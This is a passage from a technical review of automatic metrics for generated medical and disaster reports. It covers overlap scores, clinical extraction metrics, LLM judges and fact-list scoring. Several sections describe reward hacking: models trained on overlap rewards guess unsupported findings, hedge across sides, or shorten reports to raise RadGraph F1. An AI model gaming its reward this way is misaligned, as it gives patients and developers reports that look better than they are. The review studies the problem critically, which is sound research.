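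Evidence from outside medicine is scarcer. In law, the scores for the Swiss court headnotes described earlier also correlated weakly with experts' ratings.

### Situation reports and the effect of length

Disaster reports with higher BERTScores tended to be less complete. Kumar evaluated 261 machine-written situation reports and 121 professional ones on five disasters. He compared the metrics using only the 193 machine-written reports on Cyclone Idai and Hurricanes Irma and Maria, because the other two disasters had too few professional reports to serve as references. A language model scored completeness by giving each report full, half or no credit for each of 15 expected types of information.

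ROUGE-L did not correlate significantly with coverage for any of the three events. Its Spearman correlation was 0.07 for Idai, and the sign changed between events. BERTScore's correlations with coverage were all significant and negative, between −0.43 and −0.47.

Length explains part of this. On Idai, longer reports covered more types of information (a correlation of 0.532) but had lower BERTScores (−0.446). Coverage and BERTScore would therefore tend to move in opposite directions even if they had no other connection. A partial correlation estimates what remains when length is held constant. With $x$ for BERTScore, $y$ for coverage and $z$ for length, it is

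$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy}-r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}} = \frac{-0.426+0.446\times0.532}{\sqrt{(1-0.446^2)(1-0.532^2)}} \approx -0.25$$

Among reports of similar length, the more complete ones still tended to score lower, though the link was much weaker. This is possibly because the professional reports did not cover every type of information either. If a machine report includes a section on schools and that day's professional report does not, the section makes the machine report more complete but has little to match in the reference.

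The negative correlations depend on coverage grades assigned by a language model, which limits what they can show. To check the grades, Kumar graded 100 items from the Idai reports without seeing the model's answers, and the two agreed on 91%. A different model graded the reports on Irma and Maria. It agreed with Kumar on only 83% of the Idai items, and its agreement was weaker for machine-written reports than for professional ones. The result is therefore less secure for the two hurricanes than for Idai.

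Coverage also doesn't measure accuracy, since a report gets credit for a section on casualties even if its numbers are wrong. The machine reports' recall of official figures was only 5 to 11% overall, but it was higher for deaths, injuries and missing people, at 33% for Idai, 52% for Irma and 12.5% for Maria. Kumar correlated the metrics only with coverage, so the study doesn't show whether BERTScore is higher or lower for reports with more accurate figures.

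Replacing the overlap metric with a general LLM judge did not solve the problem. Kumar asked a model to rate each report's usefulness, clarity, organisation and credibility without showing it the list of 15 information types. Its ratings correlated positively with coverage for Idai and negatively for both hurricanes, but none of the correlations was significant after correction for the number of tests.

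### When overlap scores are good enough

Despite these results, there is a reasonable case for keeping overlap metrics, because they are cheap where references already exist and the same software with the same settings gives the same score every time. Experts cost far more. Reiter and Belz put the cost of testing whether computer-generated letters helped people stop smoking at £75,000 over 20 months. More typical studies of a text's effect on its users cost about £20,000 over six months.

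Automatic metrics no longer save time if someone has to write the reference texts first. Reiter and Belz estimate that an experienced clinician could need two to three months to write 100 reference texts for neonatal intensive care, because clinicians do not normally write such summaries.

More complex methods are not always better. In the consultation-note study, matching medical concepts did worse than ROUGE-L. Wang and colleagues tested Delta-EI, a metric designed to compare the direction of treatment effects. Lower Delta-EI scores are better, and their correlation with the annotators' judgement of direction was only −0.06.

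Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, reached a similar conclusion about short descriptions of hotels. Word overlap had a 0.63 correlation with human judgements and often outperformed more complex methods on types of data those methods were not designed for. LLM judges were unreliable because they marked far too many errors or far too few. The human judges checked whether the descriptions were faithful to the hotel data the system had received, so the result supports word overlap mainly as a test of whether a short text stays close to its source. Long specialist reports are harder to assess this way because the writer selects and interprets evidence.

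The main defence of ROUGE is that Lin validated it on system averages, where errors on individual texts can cancel out, but this defence is weaker when the systems are similar in quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, note that the usual tests include pairs of systems far apart in quality, while researchers normally need to compare systems with similar scores. When they included only pairs whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement was close to zero.

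A simple model shows why. The difference $D$ between two systems' average scores has three parts:

$$D = aQ + S + E$$

$Q$ is the real difference in quality and $a$ is how strongly the metric responds to it. $S$ is any advantage that one system consistently gets from its style or length, such as using the same terms as the radiologists who wrote the references. $E$ is random variation between reports.

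If one system is much worse than the other, $aQ$ is large and the metric ranks them correctly. In the wind forecasts, for example, every metric scored the random system lowest. If the systems are close in quality, $S$ and $E$ can decide the order. A larger test set reduces $E$, and Deutsch and colleagues recommend scoring systems on the full test set for a more precise estimate. But a larger test set does not reduce $S$. Even with 10,000 reports, a difference in style can produce a statistically certain gap in scores that does not show which system gets more facts right.

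Overlap scores are therefore most useful for detecting large changes. If a system's ROUGE score halves after an update, something has probably gone wrong, such as a missing section or garbled output. The scores are also easier to interpret when two versions of a system produce reports of the same style and length, because $S$ is then small. A one-point gain over a competitor's system is little reason to prefer either system, because the competitor's may use different terms and produce longer reports.

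## What happens when overlap scores rank or train systems

A metric that measures the quality of existing systems fairly well can stop doing so once developers try to raise it. Among systems built without ROUGE in mind, the better ones may score higher because they get more right. But a developer who selects or trains for a high ROUGE score keeps any change that raises it, whether the gain comes from better facts, more typical phrases or a more favourable length.

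### When a guess raises the score

Suppose a candidate has $c$ words, of which $M$ match a reference of $r$ words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is $2M/(c+r)$. The system could add a statement of $k$ words. With probability $p$ the reference contains that statement and all $k$ words match, and otherwise none do. The expected score after adding it is

$$\frac{2(M+pk)}{c+k+r}$$

which is higher than before whenever

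$$p > \frac{M}{c+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

At an F1 of 0.3, adding a statement raises a system's average score if the statement has more than a 15% chance of being in the reference, so even one that is missing from four references out of five helps. The threshold is the same for a collapsed lung as for an old rib fracture, and the system scores better on average by leaving out either finding if its chance of being in the reference is only 5%.

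The 15% is only a rough guide, because real phrases often match in part and other metrics use different formulas. But it explains why a system might state common findings without evidence and omit rare ones. It also favors hedging. If the system cannot tell left from right, each word has about a 50% chance of matching, so naming both sides scores better than choosing one.

Khan, Sumon and colleagues (2026), in *CLASP*, measured how much typical phrasing and length contribute to scores on a benchmark where systems write breast cancer pathology reports from microscope slides. Each hospital has its own reporting format, and a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the slide 92.4% of the time. The researchers took 30 random reports from the patient's hospital and picked the one most similar to the rest. Scored as if it were the generated report, it reached a BLEU-4 of 0.135, equal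 to the published score of a recent system called BiGen. The score was 0.113 when they picked instead from the 30 reports, from any hospital, that best matched the patient's true findings.

Length mattered about as much. Their basic model wrote 109 tokens per report on average, while pathologists wrote 149. Forcing it to continue to the typical length of reports on similar slides raised BLEU-4 from 0.111 to 0.138 without retraining. The longer reports were no more reliable. Averaged over seven facts such as tumour size, they contradicted the patients' clinical records at a rate of 0.189, compared with 0.169 before.

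### A ranking of situation reports

LT4CPR's *Shared Task on Situation Report Generation* (2026), a contest at a workshop on language technology for crises, asked teams to turn social media messages into structured situation reports. An early task page, LT4CPR's *Shared Task*, describes plans for both automatic and human evaluation. According to Kumar, the official results rank systems by the mean of BERTScore F1 and BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings. The guidelines also called for comparing individual bullet points and confidence labels. The bullet-point comparison became a secondary measure, but the official program does not compare confidence labels.

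Such a ranking can show which systems' reports most resemble the organisers' references for the crises in the test, but not whether the death tolls are right or whether a report leaves out an urgent need. In Kumar's experiments, the more complete reports tended to have lower BERTScores, and averaging did not remove this pattern. For Idai and Irma, BERTScore ranked four combinations of model and prompt in exactly the reverse order of their completeness, and for Maria the rank correlation between BERTScore and completeness was −0.8. An exact reversal of four items happens by chance once in 24 times, and Kumar tested neither BLEURT nor the contest's references, so the official order may still be reasonable.

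Taking the mean of two metrics also makes the order depend on their scales. In this invented example, the rescaled column uses a BERTScore baseline of 0.83:

| System | BERTScore | BLEURT | Mean | Rescaled BERTScore | Mean with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.660 | 0.235 | 0.343 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.118 | 0.309 |

Y wins without rescaling and X wins with it. Rescaling spreads the BERTScores out and so gives them more weight in the mean.

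### A radiology leaderboard with several winners

*ReXrank* (2024) introduced a leaderboard for chest X-ray reports that shows several metrics side by side. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare 24 systems on 10,000 imaging studies from 67 US sites. These are the ranks of eight systems, calculated from the published scores, with "=" for ties. FineRadScore, like GREEN, uses a language model to find errors.

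| System | BLEU | BERTScore | GREEN | FineRadScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoERad-IU | 1 | 2 | 11 | 6= |
| VLCI-IU | 2 | 13= | 3= | 18 |
| MedVersa | 3 | 3 | 3= | 1= |
| MAIRA-2 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1= |
| Libra | 10= | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| CXRMate | 12= | 15 | 1 | 8 |
| CheXpertPlus-MIMIC | 17 | 18 | 7 | 5 |
| GPT-4V | 23 | 23 | 10 | 22 |

A different system scores highest on each of BLEU, BERTScore and GREEN. Across all 24 systems, the Spearman correlation between the BLEU and GREEN rankings is about 0.61. The same system ranks last on both, but a developer choosing the top system would pick MoERad-IU by BLEU and CXRMate by GREEN.

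MoERad-IU's high ranking comes largely from normal X-rays, where it had the highest BLEU and BERTScore results and 90% of its reports had no significant error. On abnormal X-rays, only 38% of its reports had no significant error, and it fell to 13th by FineRadScore. An overall average doesn't show this difference, which matters to a hospital that mainly wants help with abnormal images.

The error-counting metrics disagree about GPT-4V and VLCI-IU, so they do not settle the question. On the smaller Indiana test set, MAIRA-2 ranked third by FineRadScore and 23rd by GREEN, a gap so wide that one of the scores may be a mistake. MedVersa ranked in the top three on all four metrics, which is better evidence of quality than first place on any one of them.

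The choice of test set can matter even more. MoERad-IU also ranked first by BLEU on the Indiana reports but 21st on MIMIC-CXR. It ranked 20th there by GREEN, so wording alone does not explain the drop.

### Choosing among a system's own drafts

A metric can also select reports one at a time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, had one model write eight reports for each X-ray and kept the report that was most similar, on average, to the other seven. No radiologist's report was involved in the choice. They repeated the selection with different measures of similarity and then scored the chosen reports against the radiologists' own:

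| Similarity measure used to choose | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | RadGraph F1 | Five disease labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0.227 | 0.515 | 0.201 | 0.503 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.243 | 0.529 | 0.218 | 0.520 |
| BERTScore | 0.242 | 0.542 | 0.228 | 0.531 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.241 | 0.535 | 0.239 | 0.536 |
| Five disease labels | 0.227 | 0.514 | 0.203 | 0.523 |

For most measures, choosing reports by the measure raised its own score the most, so a developer who chooses reports by BERTScore and then reports BERTScore will overstate the improvement. Choosing by ROUGE-L or BERTScore also raised the two clinical scores, and choosing by BERTScore gave better results on the disease labels than choosing by the labels themselves. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the labels' weak result to drafts agreeing most easily on what is absent, which favours reports that mention fewer abnormalities.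 They had no radiologists judge the results.

### ROUGE and BLEU as training rewards

Training is a harder test of a metric than choosing among drafts, because the system itself changes to suit the score. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) compared optimising for ROUGE with optimising for the predictions of a model trained to judge which of two summaries people would prefer. Optimising for ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and at a lower quality, than optimising for the predicted preferences. Optimising too far for the predicted preferences eventually made the summaries worse as well.

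Recent radiology systems often use a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several reports for the same image, and a reward function scores each one. A report with reward $R_i$ then receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

and training makes reports with a positive advantage more likely. All the reports in a group face the same reference, which suits overlap metrics, since Xu and colleagues found BERTScore more informative within a study than across studies. But the model also learns any habits that the references share, so it picks up the house style and the usual statements along with the facts.

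Khan and colleagues measured the effect of an overlap reward on their pathology system. They first trained it in the ordinary way, to predict the next word of pathologists' reports, and then by reinforcement learning with the sum of BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L as the reward:

| | Before the overlap reward | After | Pathologists' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.1383 | 0.1425 | |
| ROUGE-L | 0.289 | 0.301 | |
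| Rate of contradicting clinical records | 0.185 | 0.232 | 0.052 |
| Reports stating lymph-node status | 88% | 95% | 80% |
| Reports stating hormone or HER2 receptor status | 48–50% | 67% | 35–39% |

The scores went up slightly and contradictions rose by a quarter. Most of the new contradictions concerned lymph nodes and hormone receptors. Pathologists measure receptors with a separate stain, so the standard slide given to the system does not show them directly. But more than a third of the references mention them, well above the rough 15% threshold, and the words "estrogen receptor" match the reference whether the result is positive or negative.

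The finished system also named both breasts in 67 of 92 test reports, although a slide does not show which breast it came from. Only 12 of the pathologists' reports named both. The formula predicts this hedging because, as Khan and colleagues explain, a report that names both sides always matches the side in the reference.

They then made the system withhold receptor status. The contradiction rate fell from 0.232 to 0.130, but BLEU-4 also fell, from 0.1425 to 0.1265, so a developer choosing by BLEU-4 would have rejected this version. Withholding receptor status also removes the receptor statements that were correct. The contradiction rates depend on a small language model's readings of the reports. When it read the pathologists' own reports, its readings agreed with the records in 76 to 95% of cases, depending on the fact.

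### Evidence in favour of overlap rewards

Chest X-ray reports gave a more favourable result. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* trained the same model, RadVLM, with four different rewards. GLEU is a variant of BLEU, and RadCliQ combines BERTScore and BLEU with two clinical metrics. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | 14 disease labels (F1) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Characters per report |
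|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 53.3 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 59.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
| BERTScore | 29.0 | 61.6 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 59.2 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 48.8 | 18.4 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |

The GLEU and BERTScore rewards improved every metric, including the clinical ones. The reward based only on clinical terms and their relations did worst. The model learned to write reports less than half as long, which raised RadGraph F1 by one point and lowered every other score. This is called reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing the task better. Rewarding content is therefore not automatically safer than rewarding wording.

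According to the study, GREEN tends to favour longer reports, which may explain why the model trained with GLEU scored higher on it than the one trained with RadCliQ. Length cannot explain the gain over the original model, whose reports were almost exactly as long as those of the GLEU-trained model. But every score in the table is automatic and compares the report with the same kind of reference that the model trained on. If the references contain statements that an image cannot support, a model that learned to guess them would score higher on all of these metrics.

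In *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained their system, UniRG-CXR, with both overlap and clinical rewards. These were BLEU, BERTScore, disease labels, RadGraph F1 and CheXprompt, which uses a language model to count clinical errors. With all five, errors per report fell steadily during training. Without CheXprompt, the error count fluctuated and did not consistently improve, even though the reward still included the two other clinical metrics.

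This comparison also used CheXprompt to count errors, so some of its advantage was built in. Four radiologists found fewer errors in the finished system's reports than in those of GPT-5, MedGemma and MedVersa and rated them higher, which is better evidence for the system. They did not read reports from the version without CheXprompt, so their ratings do not show which part of the reward helped.

Outside medicine, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU can be a useful reward for training models to follow general instructions, provided the references are good. The same could plausibly hold for some specialist reports. When a hospital's reports follow a consistent style, a model soon learns it, and more of the remaining difference between the model's reports and the references is then in the findings.

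The condition about references is harder to meet. A good answer to a general instruction can usually be written from the instruction alone, but a clinician's report often contains facts missing from the system's input. This may be why the two medical experiments had different results. The RadVLM test references contain no comparisons with earlier X-rays, while the pathology references often give receptor results from a separate test. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the studies also measured errors differently, one against references and the other against patients' records. Before using an overlap reward, a developer could at least remove from the references any statements that the system's input cannot support.

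Training also affects what a contest result means. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (2026) lists the top two teams per language in a clinical summarisation task by BERTScore, although the organisers also used an LLM judge. A team with a GRPO-trained system came first in most languages on both word overlap and semantic similarity. If a team's reward resembles the ranking metric, first place partly measures how well the team trained for that metric.

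### ROUGE as a label for correct answers

Researchers also use overlap scores to label answers as correct or incorrect when they test hallucination detectors. These detectors estimate a language model's uncertainty, on the assumption that invented answers are more likely when uncertainty is high. In a typical test, a model answers thousands of short questions, each answer is labeled correct if its ROUGE score exceeds a threshold, and researchers check whether the detector assigned more uncertainty to the incorrect answers. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect answer has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one.

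The labels can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the facts. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "the capital is Paris", ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 makes the answer incorrect. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, worked out what such errors do to the results. If a share $p$ of the labels flips at random, then

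$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With 10% of labels flipped at random, a detector scoring 0.80 drops to 0.74 and one scoring 0.70 drops to 0.66, so their order stays the same. Systematic errors can change the order. If ROUGE tends to mark long answers as incorrect, a detector that only measures length will seem to work.

To see how far a favourable label could help, Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the labelling rule that made each of 14 methods look best. They compared the result with labels from several LLM judges, averaging over the judges. The table shows how often four of the methods ranked in the top three across their question-answering tests:

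| Method | Several LLM judges | Most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the least likely token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity (how unlikely the model found its own words) | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 12.5% | 33.3% |

These figures show the worst case across many possible labels and do not isolate the effect of ROUGE. On two of the question sets, however, the rankings of the methods differed mainly by whether the labels came from n-gram metrics or LLM judges. Janiak and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *The Illusion of Progress* that ROUGE labels distort the measured performance of hallucination detectors. LLM judges are also imperfect, since their verdicts change with the model and the prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that using four judges roughly halved the variation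 in a method's measured performance.

Most of the reference answers in these tests were one or two words long. In a long report, the more likely mistake is to label a text correct when it contains a serious error. With a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.5, the inspection report that puts the crack on the wrong beam would count as correct, and the accurate report with different wording would count as incorrect. A detector that correctly flagged the beam error would then be penalized for a false alarm.

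## Methods that compare facts instead of wording

Unlike ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, content-based metrics extract information from the text, such as disease labels, findings or errors, before comparing the candidate with the reference. Rewording does not lower the score as long as the extraction gives the same result. However, extraction mistakes carry over into the score, and details that the method does not extract cannot affect it.

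### Disease labels

The simplest scheme reduces a report to a fixed list of conditions. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) trained a version of BERT to read a chest X-ray report and fill in 14 labels. Twelve are abnormalities such as pneumonia, one covers support devices such as tubes, and one is "No Finding". Each abnormality is marked positive, negative, uncertain, or blank if the report does not mention it. To score a candidate report, a metric compares its labels with those of the reference and calculates an F1 score.

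The program is nearly as accurate as a radiologist overall, with an average F1 of 0.798 against 0.805 on 687 reports. Its accuracy varies by condition, with an F1 of 0.940 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) but only 0.664 for lung lesions. It may also do worse on reports from other sources. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* found that the program's performance varied on the study's own data and introduced a second labelling program.

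The larger problem is that the labels leave out details such as size and location. A 3 cm mass in the left lung and an 8 cm mass in the right lung both count as a positive "Lung Lesion". In the pooled comparison of 624 candidate reports by Xu and colleagues, Kendall's coefficient between the CheXbert score and the number of significant errors was 0.074, so reports with more errors tended to score slightly higher. The coefficient for SRR-BERT, a similar method with 55 labels, was −0.133, so a longer list of labels may help.

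Published label scores are also hard to compare. According to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, papers use different labelling programs and averaging methods, and some score all 14 labels while others score only five common ones.

### Findings and how they connect

*RadGraph* (Jain, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) presents a more detailed scheme. Its program marks words in a report as anatomy or observations, and classes each observation as present, uncertain or absent. It then links the words. An observation can be "located at" a body part or "suggestive of" another observation, and one word can "modify" another, as "left" modifies "lung".

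RadGraph F1 compares the two sets of words and links. *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes the score as the average of two F1 values, one for words that match in text and type and one for links that match in type and in the words they join.

Suppose the reference is "small nodule in left lung" and the candidate has "right" instead of "left". Three of the four marked words match ("small", "nodule" and "lung"), for an F1 of 0.75. Two of the three links match, for an F1 of 0.667. RadGraph F1 is therefore 0.708, compared with 0.8 for ROUGE-1. The wrong side lowers the score more than it does with ROUGE, but not much more.

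Because the words have to match exactly, RadGraph F1 shares ROUGE's problem with synonyms and also scores "enlarged cardiac silhouette" 0 against "cardiomegaly".

Extracting the facts introduces errors. On new reports from the hospital that supplied its training data, the program had an F1 of 0.94 for marking words and 0.82 for linking them. On reports from another hospital, these scores fell to 0.91 and 0.73. Two radiologists also agreed less about the links in the second hospital's reports (0.745) than in the first's (0.947), so ambiguous text probably explains part of the drop.

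These errors can lower the score of a correct report that is worded differently from the reference, because the program may misread one text and not the other. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (2026) argues that these errors put the highest achievable score for a perfectly faithful report well below 1. That argument doesn't apply to a report identical to the reference, which would still score 1 because the program would make the same mistakes in both texts.

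### Medical terms compared by embedding

Zhao and colleagues designed RaTEScore to accept synonyms. One model extracts medical terms and gives each a type: anatomy, abnormality, disease, absent abnormality or absent disease. Another, trained on medical terms and their definitions, turns each term into an embedding, so that "lung" and "pulmonary" end up close together. For each candidate term $j$, the metric finds the reference term with the most similar embedding and calculates

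$$s_j = \begin{cases} \cos_j & \text{if the two terms have the same type} \\ p\cos_j & \text{if they do not} \end{cases} \qquad S = \frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The factor $p$ is a penalty for a difference in type. If the candidate reports a pleural effusion and the reference rules one out, the term is the same in both, so only this penalty distinguishes them. The weights $w_j$ let abnormalities count for more than normal findings. Zhao and colleagues fitted $p$ and the weights to radiologists' ratings. The metric repeats the calculation from the reference's side and combines the two results as in F1.

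None of the five types is a measurement, so RaTEScore has no direct way to compare sizes. The 400 edited X-ray reports of Li and colleagues show what this and the other omissions mean in practice. These are average scores from 0 to 100:

| Change | CheXbert, harmful | CheXbert, harmless | RadGraph F1, harmful | RadGraph F1, harmless | RaTEScore, harmful | RaTEScore, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
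| All pairs | 87.7 | 90.4 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 89.2 | 76.4 |
| Location stated differently | 99.9 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 61.3 | 93.1 | 78.0 |
| Size or distance | 94.4 | 95.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 | 96.8 | 78.1 |
| Negation | 69.2 | 83.8 | 89.2 | 39.1 | 91.7 | 64.6 |
| Uncertainty | 60.3 | 89.7 | 86.3 | 83.5 | 92.7 | 88.6 |

Like ROUGE, RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore gave the harmful versions higher scores than the harmless ones, although trimming the harmless pairs again explains part of the gap.

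CheXbert's scores depend closely on its list of labels. They fall when an edit reverses a diagnosis or turns a possible pneumonia into a definite one, but they stay almost at 100 when a finding is in the wrong place.

### Counting errors with a language model

Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, gave up the fixed list and had a language model read both reports. The model counts the findings on which they agree and sorts the candidate's errors into six categories: false findings, missing findings, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that the reference does not make, and missing comparisons. It also decides whether each error could change a clinical decision. The score is

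$$\text{GREEN} = \frac{\text{matched findings}}{\text{matched findings} + \text{significant errors}}$$

or 0 if no findings match. Insignificant errors do not count.

The short X-ray report used earlier has six findings, including a nodule in the left lung. If the model compares the reports correctly, a candidate that uses "osseous" instead of "bony" scores 1, while one that puts the nodule in the right lung has five matches and one significant error, so it scores 0.833. ROUGE-1 gave both candidates 0.967.

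GREEN is still an average, so a report with $m$ matched findings and one significant error scores $m/(m+1)$, which is 0.75 for three matches and 0.952 for 20. Every significant error also counts the same, whether the model missed a collapsed lung or misplaced a small nodule.

This may help explain why GREEN could not separate the harmful from the harmless versions of the edited reports. The harmful versions still contain correct text, which GREEN counts as matched findings. But when a text is trimmed to one finding, a single harmless difference that the model wrongly counts as significant lowers the score to 0.

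Ostmeier and colleagues had GPT-4 annotate 100,000 pairs of chest X-ray reports and trained a smaller open model, GREEN, to do the same task. On the ReXVal ratings, GREEN's count of significant errors differed from an individual radiologist's by 1.02 on average, while two radiologists differed by 0.83. Kendall's coefficient between the GREEN score and the radiologists' total number of errors was 0.63, compared with 0.56 for ROUGE-L. The number of errors GREEN listed correlated more strongly, at 0.79, so it is a better guide than the score for a developer who wants to know how many mistakes a report contains.

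### Results on a second set of reports

*GEMA-Score* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues) divides the evaluation among several language-model agents. One extracts each disease with its location, severity and degree of certainty, another compares these details with the reference, and a third grades the language. The factual comparison makes up 80% of the final score.

They tested it on ReXVal and on RadEvalX, the 100 Indiana reports in which two radiologists had agreed on the errors. The table gives Kendall correlations with the number of significant errors, where higher values are better. The ranges for GEMA-Score span the results from nine underlying language models.

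| Metric | ReXVal | RadEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.265 | −0.101 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.452 | 0.201 |
| METEOR | 0.495 | 0.154 |
| RaTEScore | 0.507 | 0.177 |
| RadGraph F1 | 0.551 | 0.130 |
| GREEN | 0.647 | 0.347 |
| GEMA-Score | 0.621 to 0.678 | 0.399 to 0.466 |

Every metric did worse on RadEvalX. The two methods that use a language model to look for errors kept a clear lead, but RadGraph F1 and RaTEScore fell slightly below ROUGE-L. RadEvalX has only 100 reports, so the order of those three is uncertain. Even so, extracting medical terms does not guarantee a better metric than counting words.

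ReXVal may also make newer metrics look better than they are, since many of them, including GREEN, use its six error categories. Ostmeier and colleagues themselves warn that new scores may overfit to ReXVal.

### LLM judges with and without a rubric

A developer can use an LLM judge without a fixed procedure, by asking a general language model which of two reports is better or how good a report is. Alternatively, the developer can give the model a rubric that specifies what to look for, how to classify it and how to turn the result into a score.

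Ostmeier and colleagues compared the two approaches. Two radiologists chose the better of two candidate reports for 100 X-rays, and the researchers kept the cases where the radiologists agreed. GPT-4 matched their choice in 68% of cases when it listed errors and the GREEN formula produced the score, but in only 23% when asked directly which report it preferred. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the direct question probably failed for some reason beyond a lack of medical knowledge, such as its wording or the form of the answers.

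*FineRadScore* (Huang, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) asked a model for the smallest set of line-by-line corrections that would make a candidate agree with the reference, with a severity rating for each. A prompt with five worked examples consistently outperformed one without any. Claude 3 Opus corrected at least 88% of the lines that radiologists had deleted or rewritten, but in one of the two data sets it also changed 27% of the lines they had left alone. The test was fairly easy because the reference was the candidate after a radiologist had corrected it, so most of the wording was the same.

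Objecting to harmless differences is a common fault of LLM judges. Lu and colleagues gave eight language models a detailed rubric and the 400 edited X-ray reports. In the one-step version, the model listed the differences and rated their severity in a single answer. In the two-step version, it listed the differences first and then rated each separately, using criteria for that type of error. The table shows how often the verdicts were right:

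| Judge | Harmful, one step | Harmless, one step | Harmful, two steps | Harmless, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.0% | 98.0% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% | 42.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 57.5% | 65.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% | 53.5% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% | 64.0% | 97.5% | 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% | 23.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
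| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% | 8.0% | 95.5% | 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% | 9.0% | 67.0% | 67.5% |

Most of the judges caught nearly all the harmful errors but also flagged many harmless rewrites as harmful. Qwen3-8B labeled almost everything harmful, so its 96.5% score does not show that it can tell the two apart. Medical training did not prevent judges from flagging harmless rewrites.

Rating each difference separately improved GPT-5.1's results but made Claude's much worse, so a more elaborate rubric is not always better. Results depend heavily on the procedure, even with the same model. GPT-5.1's average over the two halves was 70.5% in one step, 82.3% in two steps, 77.5% with the FineRadScore procedure, and 68% with RadFact, which checks whether each sentence of one report follows from the other.

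The figures for harmless rewrites may be somewhat too low because the scoring rule that Lu and colleagues describe counts a pair as harmless only if the judge lists at least one insignificant difference. A judge that correctly found no difference worth listing would get no credit.

Lu and colleagues also trained small models on their 4,000 synthetic pairs. MedGemma-4B then classified 75.5% of the harmful and 80% of the harmless pairs correctly in one step, which makes it a cheap alternative to a commercial model. This result needs some caution too, because Claude had used the 400 test pairs to write the error descriptions behind the training data, although it was instructed not to copy or paraphrase those pairs.

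The problem can be worse outside radiology when the judge has no rubric. In Kumar's study of situation reports, the general judge's scores had no consistent positive or negative relationship with completeness.

### Lists of required facts

Another approach is to decide in advance what a good report must contain. It goes back to the Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau proposed in 2004 for news summaries. Several people summarise the same articles, and an assessor groups the clauses that express the same fact. Each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it.

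In an example that Mayfield and colleagues reproduce, all four human summaries mention that two Libyans were accused of the Lockerbie bombing, and three give 1991 as the year of the indictment. A new summary gets 4 points for including the accusation and 3 for the date, regardless of wording. An invented fact adds no points and does not directly lower the score, because the method treats it like any other content not on the list.

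Mayfield and colleagues adapted the idea to generated reports in a framework called ARGUE. An assessor writes questions that the report should answer, lists the acceptable answers, and records which source documents support each one. The system that writes the report never sees this list. For the inspection example, it could look like this:

| Question | Acceptable answers | A (wrong) | B (correct) | C (incomplete) |
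|---|---|---|---|---|
| What damage is there? | a crack | yes | yes | no |
| How long is the crack? | 3 cm, 30 mm | no | yes | no |
| Where is the crack? | north support beam, northern girder | no | yes | no |
| Is there corrosion? | no corrosion, no rust | yes | yes | yes |
| Score | | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

Candidate B ranks first instead of last. Candidate C omits the crack and mentions the north beam only as a place without corrosion, so it misses three of the four facts. The owner might still disagree with the order of A and C, since A reports a crack but the repair crew would go to the wrong beam. An engineer would have to choose the weights for the four questions, and different weights could change the order.

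This score measures only recall, so ARGUE adds a precision score for the report's sentences. A sentence lowers precision if the document it cites does not support it. Suppose each candidate is one sentence that cites the inspector's notes. A contradicts the notes and gets a precision of 0, while B and C both get 1. If B added a second sentence about a loose bolt that the notes don't mention, it would still have 4 of 4 facts, but its precision would fall to 0.5.

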